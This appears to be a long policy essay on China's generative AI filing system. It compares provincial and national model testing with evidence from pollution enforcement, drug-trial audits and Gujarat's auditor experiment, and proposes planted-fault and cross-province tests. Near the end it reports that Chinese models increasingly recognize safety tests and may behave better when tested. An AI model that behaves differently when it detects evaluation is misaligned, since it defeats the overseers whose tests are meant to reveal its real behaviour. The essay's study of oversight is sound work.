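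Public ratings can keep up the pressure after inspectors leave. In a randomized study, *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality*, some city governments were publicly rated on how openly they disclosed pollution information. In those cities, firms broke emission limits on about 37% fewer days, although this estimate is imprecise. The chance that a city had any violation in a given month fell by about 13%. The effects lasted at least five years.

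### The 2015 check of drug trial data

Drug regulation provides the clearest Chinese example of a national agency re-checking evidence that had already passed a local review. On 22 July 2015, the China Food and Drug Administration ordered the companies behind 1,622 pending drug applications to check whether their clinical trial data were genuine and complete.

Provincial officials should already have examined most of this evidence. Under the agency's *Provisions for Drug Registration (Abolished)*, then in force, a provincial drug office had to inspect a domestic applicant's raw data on site and send its opinion to the national reviewers. The office had five days to organize this. Imported drugs were an exception because their makers applied directly to the national agency.

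The order gave companies until 25 August to either withdraw their applications or submit a report on their data with a signed promise that it was true. Provincial offices had to supervise these self-checks and report any problems they found by 8 September. The national agency would then analyze the reports and carry out unannounced inspections. It threatened to refuse all applications from dishonest companies for three years, blacklist the people responsible and disqualify hospitals that had falsified trials.

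The results have often been misreported, partly because the totals use different bases. The Pharma Letter's *China FDA official views new drug clinical trial data verification* (2016) reports that 193 of the 1,622 applications were exempt because they did not need the usual trials. Of the remaining 1,429, companies had withdrawn 1,193 (83%) by the end of June 2016, and the agency had rejected another 30 (2%), according to the agency's own figures, reported by Fassbender (2016) in *CFDA*. BioWorld's *CFDA continues reforms, cracks down on dubious drug approval applications* gives a slightly lower count of 1,171 withdrawals, and only 17 approvals, by the same date.

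Most companies did not withdraw at the first opportunity. By 28 August 2015, they had withdrawn 317 applications and submitted self-check reports for 1,094, according to the *Inspection Report for Drug Clinical Trial Data* (2016) from CFDI, the drug agency's inspection center. Inspections began in October, and the agency announced its first 11 rejections on 11 November. Between 26 November and 20 January, it published lists of 805 more withdrawals. Many companies that had vouched for their data in August evidently changed their minds once they saw that the agency was carrying out inspections.

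This took surprisingly few inspections. By the end of June 2016, inspectors had examined only 68 of the 1,429 drugs, about 5%, so the threat of inspection had removed far more applications than the inspections themselves.

Some newspapers concluded that about 80% of Chinese trial data were fraudulent, and one trade report, Outsourcing-Pharma's *Over 1,000 Chinese NDAs rejected* (2016), said that 81% of the applications contained fraudulent data. The agency denied this. It said that only some of the data were untrue, and that some companies had withdrawn because their records were incomplete or their trials had broken the rules of good practice. It was investigating 27 applications, and 11 hospitals and research contractors, for suspected fraud. But 27 is a minimum, because the agency never inspected most of the withdrawn applications. Of the 117 applications it had finished checking by September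 2016, it rejected 30 (26%) for authenticity problems, even though their makers had not withdrawn them.

A provincial official who examined the raw data could have noticed many of the faults that inspectors found. In one case, a laboratory analysis was dated April to July 2010, but the machine that supposedly performed it did not pass its factory inspection until March 2011. In another, an employee who joined a hospital in August 2008 had filled in its temperature records from January of that year. Some studies that were supposed to compare a generic drug with the original had used the generic for both, so the two matched.

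The evidence does not show why the provinces had missed such problems. They may have lacked time or skill, or they may have been protecting local companies. The national agency encouraged companies to withdraw applications by promising not to investigate further. In a later round of the same program, it named companies that withdrew before an inspection but did not investigate them, according to CFDI's *CFDA issues the Announcement of the Registration Application of Self-examination and Inspection* (2017). This cleared doubtful applications quickly, but nobody learned what had gone wrong in each case or whether a provincial office had known.

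The program continued for at least two years. In July 2017 the agency listed another 135 withdrawn applications from 106 companies, according to CFDI's *CFDA issues the Announcement of withdrawal registration applications for 135 drugs* (2017).

### Independent evidence, surprise and consequences

The checks that worked all gave the national authority evidence that local officials could not edit. Air monitors sent their readings directly to Beijing, and drug inspectors checked the original laboratory records. Where the people under scrutiny still controlled the evidence, as the power stations did, the reported improvement could be larger than the actual improvement in air quality.

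Drug inspections uncovered fraud even when companies had advance notice, because a company cannot change the date on which a machine left the factory. From March 2016, the drug agency's inspection center announced its visits ten working days in advance and let companies withdraw during that time. Surprise matters more when a problem can be fixed just for the visit, as when a power station turns on its pollution controls. An AI model is more like the power station, because a company can add a filter or retrain the model within days. Officials who announced an inspection of a model would need to have kept a copy of the version they approved.

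The third ingredient is a consequence for the local official. The drug check is a weaker precedent for this than the pollution campaigns, because its penalties fell on companies, hospitals and research contractors. The order set no penalties for provincial offices that had accepted false data, so it may have made companies more honest without making provincial reviews stricter. Central environmental inspections, however, counted in local leaders' own assessments, and cities that were only at risk of a visit also cleaned up.

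### Whether the CAC runs its own test

The CAC's review, the last stage of an AI filing, may or may not be an independent measurement. It is independent if CAC officials test the model themselves, using questions the province has not seen. If they mainly read what the province sends, the review is closer to the old air quality system, in which local bureaus reported their own figures and nobody checked them.

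Public information does not settle which description is right. The Guangzhou guide does not explain what the CAC's "technical review" involves, or whether officials use the company's test accounts or see the questions the province asked. In 2024, Bit Wise found no official information on what the CAC or its contractors test. The lawyers disagree about whether provinces test models. If some provinces only forward papers, the CAC or a contractor must be doing the first real test of those models. If the provinces do test, the CAC may be repeating their work, testing something different or relying on their results.

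The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how often the CAC overturns a provincial pass. A model that fails the CAC's review can be resubmitted later and, if approved, appear on the list like any other.

Even a published overturn rate would be hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean that the province tests well or that the CAC tests badly. Suppose a province sends the CAC 100 models, of which 10 are unsafe. The CAC would send back seven if its test catches 70% of unsafe models, but only one if it catches 10%. With the better test, the CAC would also send back about one model from a much stricter province that let through only one or two unsafe models.

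A company whose model fails at the national stage has to start again, but the guide mentions no penalty for the provincial office that passed the model. A rejection could still hurt officials' internal assessments, which outsiders don't see, just as the environmental inspections affected local leaders' assessments. However, there is no public sign that a provincial cyberspace office has been held responsible for a model that the CAC rejected, and Bit Wise's account of the procedure does not mention such a case.

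The CAC also has its own reasons to avoid lengthy re-tests. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing of large models and lower companies' compliance costs, while also improving standards for safety testing. With both aims, the CAC may prefer to leave routine cases to the provinces, which would be reasonable if it knew which provinces' tests it could trust.

The CAC could check how well a provincial office tests models by asking a cooperative company to submit one with known faults, without telling the office. If the office missed an obvious fault, the CAC would know that its testing was weak, even if its paperwork looked good. A few such submissions a year would take few resources, and every province would have to treat each new application as a possible test of its own work. The planted faults should include a dangerous capability as well as forbidden political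 content, because a province that expects to be tested only on politics can prepare only for that.

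## Who appoints and pays the tester

How strictly a tester applies the same test can depend on who hires them. Planting a faulty model can expose careless testing, but it may not make a tester stricter if the people who control the tester's income or career want local models approved.

Suppose a private testing firm finds a serious fault in a client's model. The firm makes a profit of 10 on each test, and the client will bring it five more tests if this model passes and none if it fails. Reporting the fault would cost the firm 50. If it stays silent, the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out and revoking a license worth 300, an expected loss of 30, so the firm does better to stay silent. If the regulator chose the firm and paid its fee, reporting the fault would cost the firm no business, and the risk to its license would be enough to make it report.

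Officials can lose their jobs over strict inspections. In May 2010 the government of Guzhen county, in Anhui province, removed six environmental officials, including the bureau chief, after the bureau had inspected a rubber factory three times in 20 days. The county argued that the inspections discouraged investment. *Organizing regulatory structure and local air quality* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case and explains that a county environmental bureau then had two superiors, under a system called dual leadership. The environmental bureau one level up gave it professional guidance, while the county government controlled its funding and key appointments. In practice the county government had far more influence.

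### The two superiors of a provincial cyberspace office

Provincial cyberspace offices also seem to have two superiors. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) describes the CAC as a merged Party and state body that has two names and belongs to the Party's Central Committee. Under its Party name, it is the office of a cyberspace commission chaired by Xi Jinping. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy director of the Party's propaganda department.

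The local offices appear to follow the same pattern. In a 2020 court case over a request for government information, the Shanghai office appeared under two names, one of which identified it as an office of the city's Party committee. Party committees in China normally choose the heads of their own offices, so a provincial committee probably has more say over its cyberspace officials' careers than the CAC, even though the CAC runs the filing procedure. This is hard to confirm from outside because, as DigiChina found, the CAC publishes neither its organizational structure nor its budget.

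The local Party committee answers for both political order and economic growth in the province, so its influence could make tests stricter on political content and more lenient on risks that would cause less embarrassment.

A company that disagrees with a local cyberspace office may have few formal ways to object. In 2019 a court ruled that Harbin's cyberspace office was not an administrative body that people could sue, although a year later the Shanghai office apparently did not contest its status as a defendant. If companies cannot rely on the courts, they have more reason to lobby the local leaders the office answers to.

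### The outside testers

Some of the lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise said that outside agencies test models for the CAC. Nobody has publicly identified these agencies or described their contracts.

The terms of those contracts matter more than the fact that the testers are outsiders. A contractor that the CAC chooses and pays a flat fee would have little reason to please the applicant. One hired by a provincial office might worry about losing the contract if it fails too many local models. The conflict of interest would be worst if the applicant chose the contractor, or if the contractor also sold advice on how to pass. The CAC could reduce doubts about testers' independence by publishing the tester's name with each filing and barring testers from advising applicants.

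### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required each highly polluting plant to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm that the plant chooses and pays. The rules limited how many plants each audit team could audit and how many years in a row a firm could audit the same plant, and they let the regulator withdraw the license of a firm that cheated. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

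Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this system for two years. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. The other 233 had to accept four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
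- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some control plants without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

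| Plants | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Had an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The reform cut this by 80%, to about 5%. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

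Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. But the share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. When plants exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator usually threatened to close them or ordered their power cut off. It rarely did either when they exceeded a limit slightly, so honest audits gave plants just over the limit little reason to change.

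An AI company that fails a test cannot launch its service, so honest testing should be more effective than it was in Gujarat. But this applies only to faults that can make a model fail, and a company has less reason to repair a fault hidden by an average score.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the plants with assigned auditors just when the accuracy bonuses began, which is some evidence that the bonuses had an effect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have helped, since an auditor could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

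The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, against tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300. It lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Moving environmental officials out of local control

China has tried to make its environmental officials more independent by changing who controls them. Under guidelines issued in September 2016, county environmental bureaus became branches of the city-level bureaus, which took over their funding, appointments and tasks. Provinces took control of the city monitoring centers. Provinces introduced the reform at different times, so researchers can compare places that had adopted it with places that had not.

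Li and colleagues found that the air quality index (higher means dirtier air) was 8.6% lower in reformed counties than in comparable counties after 14 weeks, and 25.1% lower after 24 weeks. They also found evidence of weaker ties between officials and local interests, and county bureaus became more likely to impose penalties. A 25% improvement in less than six months is surprisingly large for a change in who manages an office. China was running several other campaigns against air pollution at the time, which may have caused some of the improvement if they reached the reformed counties first.

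Xu, Li and Chen (2024), in *Environmental vertical management reform and data manipulation in the public sector*, tested whether the reform reduced manipulation of official figures by comparing changes in reported fine-particle pollution with changes in satellite-based estimates from 2014 to 2020. The official figures had improved faster than the satellite estimates, and the reform significantly narrowed the gap. This is weaker evidence of dishonesty than the re-checks in Gujarat. The original satellite data average pollution over areas about 55 kilometers across, so a city that cleaned only the neighborhoods around its monitors would show the same gap without falsifying anything.

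The reform helped less where local governments set higher targets for economic growth, and at very high targets the benefit may have disappeared. Giving a tester a new superior is therefore not enough if that superior also wants growth. For AI, putting testers under provincial control would change nothing, because the province already runs the test. The equivalent reform would be for the CAC to appoint and pay the testers.

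Researchers disagree about whether the environmental reform increased enforcement or only improved it. Xu and colleagues found that penalties and staff numbers both increased. Other data, from 271 cities between 2015 and 2018, show no increase in investigations, but they do show a stronger link between penalties and falling emissions after the reform. This suggests that officials could act more freely against polluters, not that they had more resources.

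### Separating assessors from the government

Before a company in China builds a factory or a dam, it needs an assessment of the likely environmental damage. Many of the agencies that wrote these assessments used to belong to the environmental departments that approved them. Zhou and Wang criticized this arrangement as self-assessment in *Decoupling Assessment from Administration*. In early 2015 the government ordered the agencies to cut their official ties by the end of 2016. All 358 did so, and 179 of them set up independent companies, according to China Daily's *All government-run EIA agencies become independent in China* (2017).

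This removed one conflict of interest but left another. A former assessor explained in Sixth Tone's *Why China's Environmental Impact Assessors Are Giving Up* that the developer hires the assessor and pays the last installment only if the government approves the project, so assessors know from the start what conclusion the client expects. Some copy old reports and change a few details, while others charge a fee to sign reports they did not write.

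In 2019 the government also stopped licensing assessment agencies, hoping that competition would improve their work. *信息中介的竞争与监管研究*, a policy brief by He Guojun and Quan Yucheng for a Tsinghua University research center, reports that the number of agencies rose from about 1,000 to more than 6,000 within a year, while the average agency's monthly workload fell from 14 cases to 3.6. In one notorious case, a single engineer signed more than 1,600 reports in four months, or about 13 a day.

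Before the change, some provinces had relied heavily on assessors from other provinces. New local agencies then took over much of this work. For each standard deviation of earlier reliance on outsiders, penalties rose by about 21% for poor reports and about 26% for skipping the assessment. The outsiders may have been more honest, or the new agencies may have done worse work because they were small and inexperienced. The figures cannot separate these two explanations.

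No comparable study isolates the effect of the earlier separation from government, but events after 2019 suggest that a tester who is independent of the regulator but depends on the applicant can be worse than no tester, because the report gives a false impression that someone has checked. The CAC would probably repeat the mistake if it let applicants choose among competing private firms for AI testing.

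### Inspectors from other places

China has also sent environmental inspectors to work outside their own provinces. In 2017 the environment ministry began a year of inspections in Beijing, Tianjin and 26 nearby cities, using 5,600 inspectors from across the country. The air improved the following winter, but the government also restricted coal heating and industrial production, so the improvement does not show whether the visiting inspectors were stricter than local ones would have been.

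The evidence on random inspections is better. In *环境监管执法效力提升抑制了企业漂绿行为吗?*, Wang Jiani, Chen Hualing and colleagues (2026) studied listed companies in heavily polluting industries from 2010 to 2023. They found that random environmental inspections reduced greenwashing (making a company look cleaner than it is) among companies on the official list of key polluters. The effect was greater where the government and the public had paid less attention to the environment. But less greenwashing does not necessarily mean less pollution. Random selection makes it harder to warn or spare a particular company, but the inspectors normally still work for the local bureau.

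### What outsiders lose in knowledge and speed

An inspector from elsewhere may not know which factory discharges waste at night or which manager has lied before. Distance also makes supervision harder. Li and colleagues found that the 2016 reform improved air quality more in counties that were close to the city that now supervised them and in those with better internet coverage. However, Du Ying, Qi Baolei and Xue Zhixin found in *地方环保机构垂直管理改革与企业碳排放* that provincial oversight weakened less with distance after the reform.

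Outside control also caused delays. In 2020 some county officials in Hebei said every enforcement notice now needed a stamp from the city bureau, and that traveling to get the stamps took at least a day each week. Other local agencies became less cooperative because the environmental officials no longer belonged to the county government. An official in Zhejiang complained that they used to sit in the front row at government meetings and now sat in the third.

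These problems should be smaller for AI. A tester can use a test account from anywhere, and the same national standard applies in every province. Local knowledge still helps in judging some things, such as whether an answer about a local scandal is false or whether a model is safe in a minority language. The home office could write the questions on those topics and describe any past problems with the company, while someone else runs the test. It could continue to advise applicants and supervise services after launch, where its knowledge of local companies is most useful.

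### Sending AI applications to another province

To assign AI applications randomly, the CAC would have to receive each one, pick a testing office at random from outside the applicant's home province, and send that office the documents and test accounts. The company should not know which office is testing its model. The testers will often recognize the company, because chatbots tend to reveal who made them, but this matters less if neither the company nor its local government knows which office to lobby.

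The CAC could assign applications to provincial offices in proportion to their testing capacity, as Duflo and colleagues did when they assigned plants to audit firms in Gujarat. Equal shares would waste Beijing's experienced testers and overload small offices. If every province has enough testers for its own applications, the provinces can exchange applications without hiring anyone, as long as no province has more than half of the total. If Beijing kept its 30% share of about 800 applications a year, it would have about 240. Its office would test 240 of the 560 applications from elsewhere, and the other provinces would test Beijing's 240 and the remaining 320 from one another.

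Choosing the testing province by draw assumes that every province has testers, which is doubtful if some offices only forward paperwork. The CAC would first have to check which offices can find planted faults and include only those in the draw. It would also have to protect trade secrets, because an account with unfiltered access to a new model could be valuable to a competitor in the testing province.

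The exchange removes a reason to be lenient but gives testers no reason to work hard on another province's applications. An office could also be too strict if it wants to delay a competitor of its local companies. Two provinces with many applications might also agree to pass each other's models. The CAC would therefore need to re-test a random sample and judge offices on the faults they missed and the faults they wrongly reported. It would also have to pay for the tests, so that no office loses money by testing thoroughly.

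The cost depends on how long a test takes, which is not public. Suppose a test takes one person ten working days, and a tester works 220 days and costs 300,000 yuan a year. The table gives the extra cost for 800 applications, beyond the testing provinces already do.

| Arrangement | Extra testers | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange applications, with one day of extra administration each | 4 | 1,400 yuan |
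| Also re-test 20% of applications | 11 | 4,100 yuan |
| Also have two offices test every application | 47 | 17,700 yuan |

The last arrangement adapts a proposal by He and Quan for environmental assessments in high-risk industries. Two randomly chosen agencies would write separate reports, and a third would investigate if they disagreed. For AI, even this would cost far less per application than the 500,000 yuan that Hangzhou offers for a completed filing. Repeated attempts would raise the cost, as would hiring specialists in biology or computer security, who are also scarce. The CAC might therefore reserve double testing for the most capable models.

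Delay is a more serious objection than cost. If the handover took a week, it would add about 12% to the two months that Beijing reports for an average filing. Companies would also lose the chance to settle problems informally with officials they know, which would delay approval of some safe models. However, those informal contacts also give companies a chance to ask for leniency.

The CAC could try the idea on a small scale by sending 100 applications to both the home office and a randomly chosen outside office, without telling either office which applications were in the trial. If the outside offices found more faults and the CAC's own tests confirmed them, the home offices were either less skilled or more lenient. The CAC could find out which by checking how well the same home offices tested applications from other provinces. On the same assumptions, the 100 extra tests would occupy fewer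 than five testers for a year.

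## How strict AI approvals have been, and how far the other evidence applies

No one has published a trial like this, or any direct measure of how many unsafe models Chinese officials catch. The public record consists of rules, interviews with lawyers, counts of approvals, and tests that outsiders have run on finished models. Researchers who know this material well disagree about whether the approvals are strict. Because the AI record is thin, the argument about local incentives relies on evidence from the regulation of pollution, food and medicines, and it holds only as far as AI testing resembles regulation in those areas.

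### Lenient rules or a strict license

The legal scholar Angela Zhang argued in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that China's AI rules do little to protect the public and mainly encourage the industry. Her best evidence is that the CAC loosened the generative AI rules between the draft of April 2023 and the final version three months later. The draft required companies to ensure that whatever their models generated was true and accurate, while the final rules require only appropriate measures and reasonable care. The CAC also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining models that had produced illegal content.

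The final rules also require prior approval only for public services that could influence public opinion, but regulators interpret that category so broadly that the limit has mattered less than Zhang expected.

Zhang also explains why the government would want to be lenient. It invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict regulation would hurt its own interests. The economy was also weak. Youth unemployment passed 20% in June 2023, after a crackdown on technology companies had cut their market value by more than $1 trillion. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe similar pressures and add that Baidu quietly lobbied for changes to the draft.

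According to Zhang, Chinese agencies have wide discretion and look to new laws for signals of what the leadership wants. If so, a provincial official unsure how strict to be could have taken the softer rules of 2023 as a hint to approve more models.

Matt Sheehan, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), describes the process in practice as closer to licensing, because regulators withheld official acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe. This review began as an informal exchange with companies, and in October 2023 a standards body drafted specific tests and pass marks. According to Pi and colleagues, companies that skip the procedure risk forced removal of the service, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible. Zhang's own article mentions that Apple had to remove more than a hundred generative AI apps from its Chinese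 store in 2023.

Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag*, went further and argued that regulators had chosen to slow generative AI down. The softening of the draft is hard to reconcile with that aim. If that was the goal, the rules did not achieve it, since according to Singer and Sheehan, DeepSeek's R1 model had put China at the global frontier by early 2025.

Zhang and Sheehan disagree less than Bit Wise suggested when it presented their views as essentially opposite. Bit Wise quoted a passage in which Zhang cites lawyers who said that many companies only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. But her article also calls the assessment before launch a licensing requirement that no other country had. Her argument that the system is lenient is mostly about which services need approval and what duties companies have, while Sheehan describes how hard it is for a covered service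 to pass. The evidence best fits a test that is difficult but covers very little. Officials hold back public chatbots until the content satisfies them, but pay much less attention to other services and other risks.

Pi and colleagues question whether officials can verify what companies submit, and that doubt applies to both views. Sheehan's paper cites a Wall Street Journal report that CAC officials at one meeting "displayed little understanding of the technical details" of ByteDance's algorithms. That meeting was about recommendation algorithms, and regulators have had several years to learn since then. But if officials still cannot check the documents, then even when they refuse a filing, they are strict only about what they can see for themselves, such as a chatbot's answers, and a company with badly chosen training data could pass easily.

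### What the growing number of approvals means

The CAC filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to Singer and Sheehan, and 446 in 2025, according to MLex (2026). It added 497 in the first ten months of 2026.

Singer and Sheehan take the acceleration as a sign that the government has become more confident that it can control what chatbots say. They also suggest that officials may worry less about chatbots than about social media, because a forbidden answer reaches only one user, whereas millions can see a viral post. If they are right, officials have less to fear from a single political slip than the earlier examples of blame avoidance would suggest. A screenshot of a private answer can still go viral, although censors can remove it.

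Like Beijing's shorter filing times, the increase could reflect easier tests or better-prepared companies. It could also reflect more applications, but the CAC does not publish how many there are.

National policy also changes over time. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. Zhang (2025), in *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom*, likewise calls China's approach business-friendly but volatile. If every province became more lenient after 2022, the likely cause was a signal from Beijing, so the change would be weak evidence about local incentives. Differences between provinces in the same year would be better evidence, but the CAC does not publish the figures needed to measure them.

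### Tests and ratings by outsiders

Several organizations now assess Chinese AI companies or their models independently. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asks experts to grade companies on their safety practices. No Chinese company was among the top three in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), but the reviewers commended several practices that Chinese rules require, including content labeling and incident reporting. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral all received failing grades, so failure was not limited to companies subject to China's filing system.

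Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing, tests the models themselves. Its monitoring platform covers 15 leading developers worldwide, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the platform was the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks, and it tracks four: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

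These results from Concordia AI's platform concern risks that the Chinese filing standard leaves out, so a model could pass an honest and thorough provincial test and still score badly. A good score would not prove that officials were strict either, because the developer may have made the model safe before any official saw it.

Outsiders also mostly see models that have already been released, so they can't tell from testing them how many unsafe models officials stopped. Suppose they test 100 approved models and find that 10 are unsafe. They would get that result if 100 companies applied and officials caught nothing, but also if 130 applied, 40 of their models were unsafe, and officials caught 30 of those.

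Counts of published safety results are also limited evidence of how strict approvals have been, because they measure what companies disclose. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine models had results available by launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure at all.

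This count measures openness, and the companies could have tested all 813 models in private. Official tests would not appear in it, because the CAC publishes little more than a service's name, its developer and its filing number. Some of the models predate generative AI filing, and others may never have needed it. The count does show how few test results outsiders can see. If a provincial office approves a dangerous model, customers and researchers usually have no published result that could raise suspicion, so the office risks little damage to its reputation.

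### Local subsidies for OpenClaw

In early 2026, a craze for the AI agent OpenClaw showed how local governments behave when national bodies urge caution. OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a person's computer, such as sending email or booking flights. The Standard's *China’s Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing’s security concerns*, KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments* and Fortune (2026) report the support listed in the table.

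| Place | Support announced or proposed in March 2026 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Longgang district, Shenzhen | Subsidies and financing for companies that build notable OpenClaw applications (draft) | 10 million yuan |
| Hefei high-tech zone | Funding for open-source AI projects such as OpenClaw | 10 million yuan |
| Wuxi | Support for advances in robotics and industry that use OpenClaw | 5 million yuan |
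| Changshu | Free installation and training, and awards for good applications | Not reported |

National bodies were worried about OpenClaw at the time. Some users reported that their agents had deleted documents or failed to follow instructions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* says that the national cyber emergency response team published a guide to using OpenClaw, and that the industry ministry and others issued security advisories. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* notes that government agencies and state-owned companies were also reportedly warned not to install it on work devices. Yet a research center under Shenzhen's health commission held an OpenClaw training session that thousands of people attended.

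The Standard reports that the concerns had emerged over the month before Longgang published its draft, so the district probably knew about them. But it did not defy an order, because the warnings were about safe use and the central government had no single policy on OpenClaw. China Policy describes the authorities as tacitly allowing local experiments. Longgang could also cite a central government report in favor of new industries, and local governments acted on Beijing's support for growth rather than on its warnings.

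A local official in eastern China described part of the motive to Nikkei Asia, in an article republished by KrASIA. She said her province had little foundation for an AI industry, but officials had to keep talking about AI or they might "appear to lag behind." This sounds more like fear of blame than hope of growth. In the earlier examples, fear of blame made officials cautious about approving products, but officials who are afraid of seeming behind have a reason to support a product before they know whether it is safe.

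The episode is limited evidence about testing, because the local governments were promoting a product and nothing suggests that they weakened an official test to do so. Chinese companies had also released their own versions, which keep data on domestic servers or the user's own machine, so some of the money may have supported safer products. The enthusiasm was also brief. Capelouto (2026) reports in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* that by September the United States had more copies of OpenClaw in use than China.

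The same city can also both promote AI and enforce the rules on it. Wuxi's high-tech district drafted 12 measures to support OpenClaw on 9 March, according to Shenzhen Government Online. MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026) reports that later that month, Wuxi's internet regulator summoned an AI company that had not registered its application or carried out the required safety evaluations. We can't tell from one case how often this happens. Qiheng Chen of the Asia Society told Domino Theory that regulators concentrate on big AI companies because startups find compliance more expensive. Small companies that build applications on filed models may therefore get less attention.

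Some local governments also set numerical goals for AI. Liaoning province, for example, plans to have an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, according to Singer and Sheehan. Such goals are a direct counterpart to the growth targets that researchers have studied.

### A test that Beijing can repeat

Inspectors had to travel to factories and hospitals to check pollution and drug trials, but AI officials can test a model from anywhere. That should make it much harder for a province to hide a fault. Evaluators outside China already test Chinese models remotely. CAISI, a US government center that evaluates AI models, has independently tested the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai.

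Repeating the content test would take few people and would be an easier task than any the drug agency had in the early 2000s. If an official needs two minutes to judge an answer, 1,000 answers take about 33 hours. At 800 filings a year, about 15 full-time testers could repeat the whole human check for every model.

The CAC could also tell when a province's score differs from its own by more than chance would explain. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions in a bank safely, and the province and the CAC each test it on 1,000 questions drawn independently from that bank. The two scores would normally be within about 2.6 percentage points of each other, so a single re-test would make a reported score of 96% look suspicious.

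This weakens the comparison with food and medicines, at least for faults that are easy to find. But reviewers may not check even when they can, and it is still unclear how much the CAC re-tests. Dangerous capabilities are also expensive to test for, whether the review is local or national.

Testing AI presents a difficulty that testing for pollution does not, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that the scenario it faced was probably fictional. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the province and the CAC could both test it honestly and reach the same wrong result.

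### Models that change after approval

A drug normally keeps the same formula after approval. When Changsheng changed how it made its vaccine, it had to falsify records to hide the change. AI companies, by contrast, change their models openly and often. The nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count each released about 17 models a year on average, or one every three weeks. Many were probably variants of other models or never went into a public service. Even so, a company could release several new models during the two months an average filing takes in Beijing.

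The rules allow for changes after approval, but leave most of the work to companies. Pi and colleagues note that companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, and the national standard asks them to reassess a model after an important update. Bit Wise finds that the CAC appears to stay in contact with companies after launch, as it does with other online platforms. It is unclear how often this leads to another official test.

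Small risks add up over many updates. If each update has a 3% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that at least one of 17 updates does so is about 40%. A province could catch every fault at the first test and still have many unsafe services a year later.

Evidence about continuous monitoring applies to AI less directly than evidence about one-time approvals, because river stations took measurements continuously, while an AI filing mainly gives officials a reason to care about the model's condition on the day of the test. The closest Chinese parallel to an AI filing is the drug factory certification of 2003 and 2004, which could not show how a company would operate afterwards.

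The way people use a model also changes. A chatbot that has passed its test may later be used to control an agent such as OpenClaw, with access to a user's files and email. Even if the provincial tester found that the chatbot never gives harmful advice, this does not show whether an agent built on it will delete the wrong documents.

### Harm outside the approving province

Local governments have a reason to be lenient when other places bear the harm. *Polluting thy neighbor* (Cai, Chen and Gong, 2016) studied counties along 24 major Chinese rivers from 1998 to 2008. In 2001 the central government gave provinces stricter targets for reducing pollution. Afterwards, the last county a river passed through before leaving a province had up to 20% more water-polluting activity than otherwise similar counties. Officials there were also more lenient in collecting pollution fees. Provinces responded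 to the stricter targets partly by letting pollution concentrate where it would flow to their neighbors.

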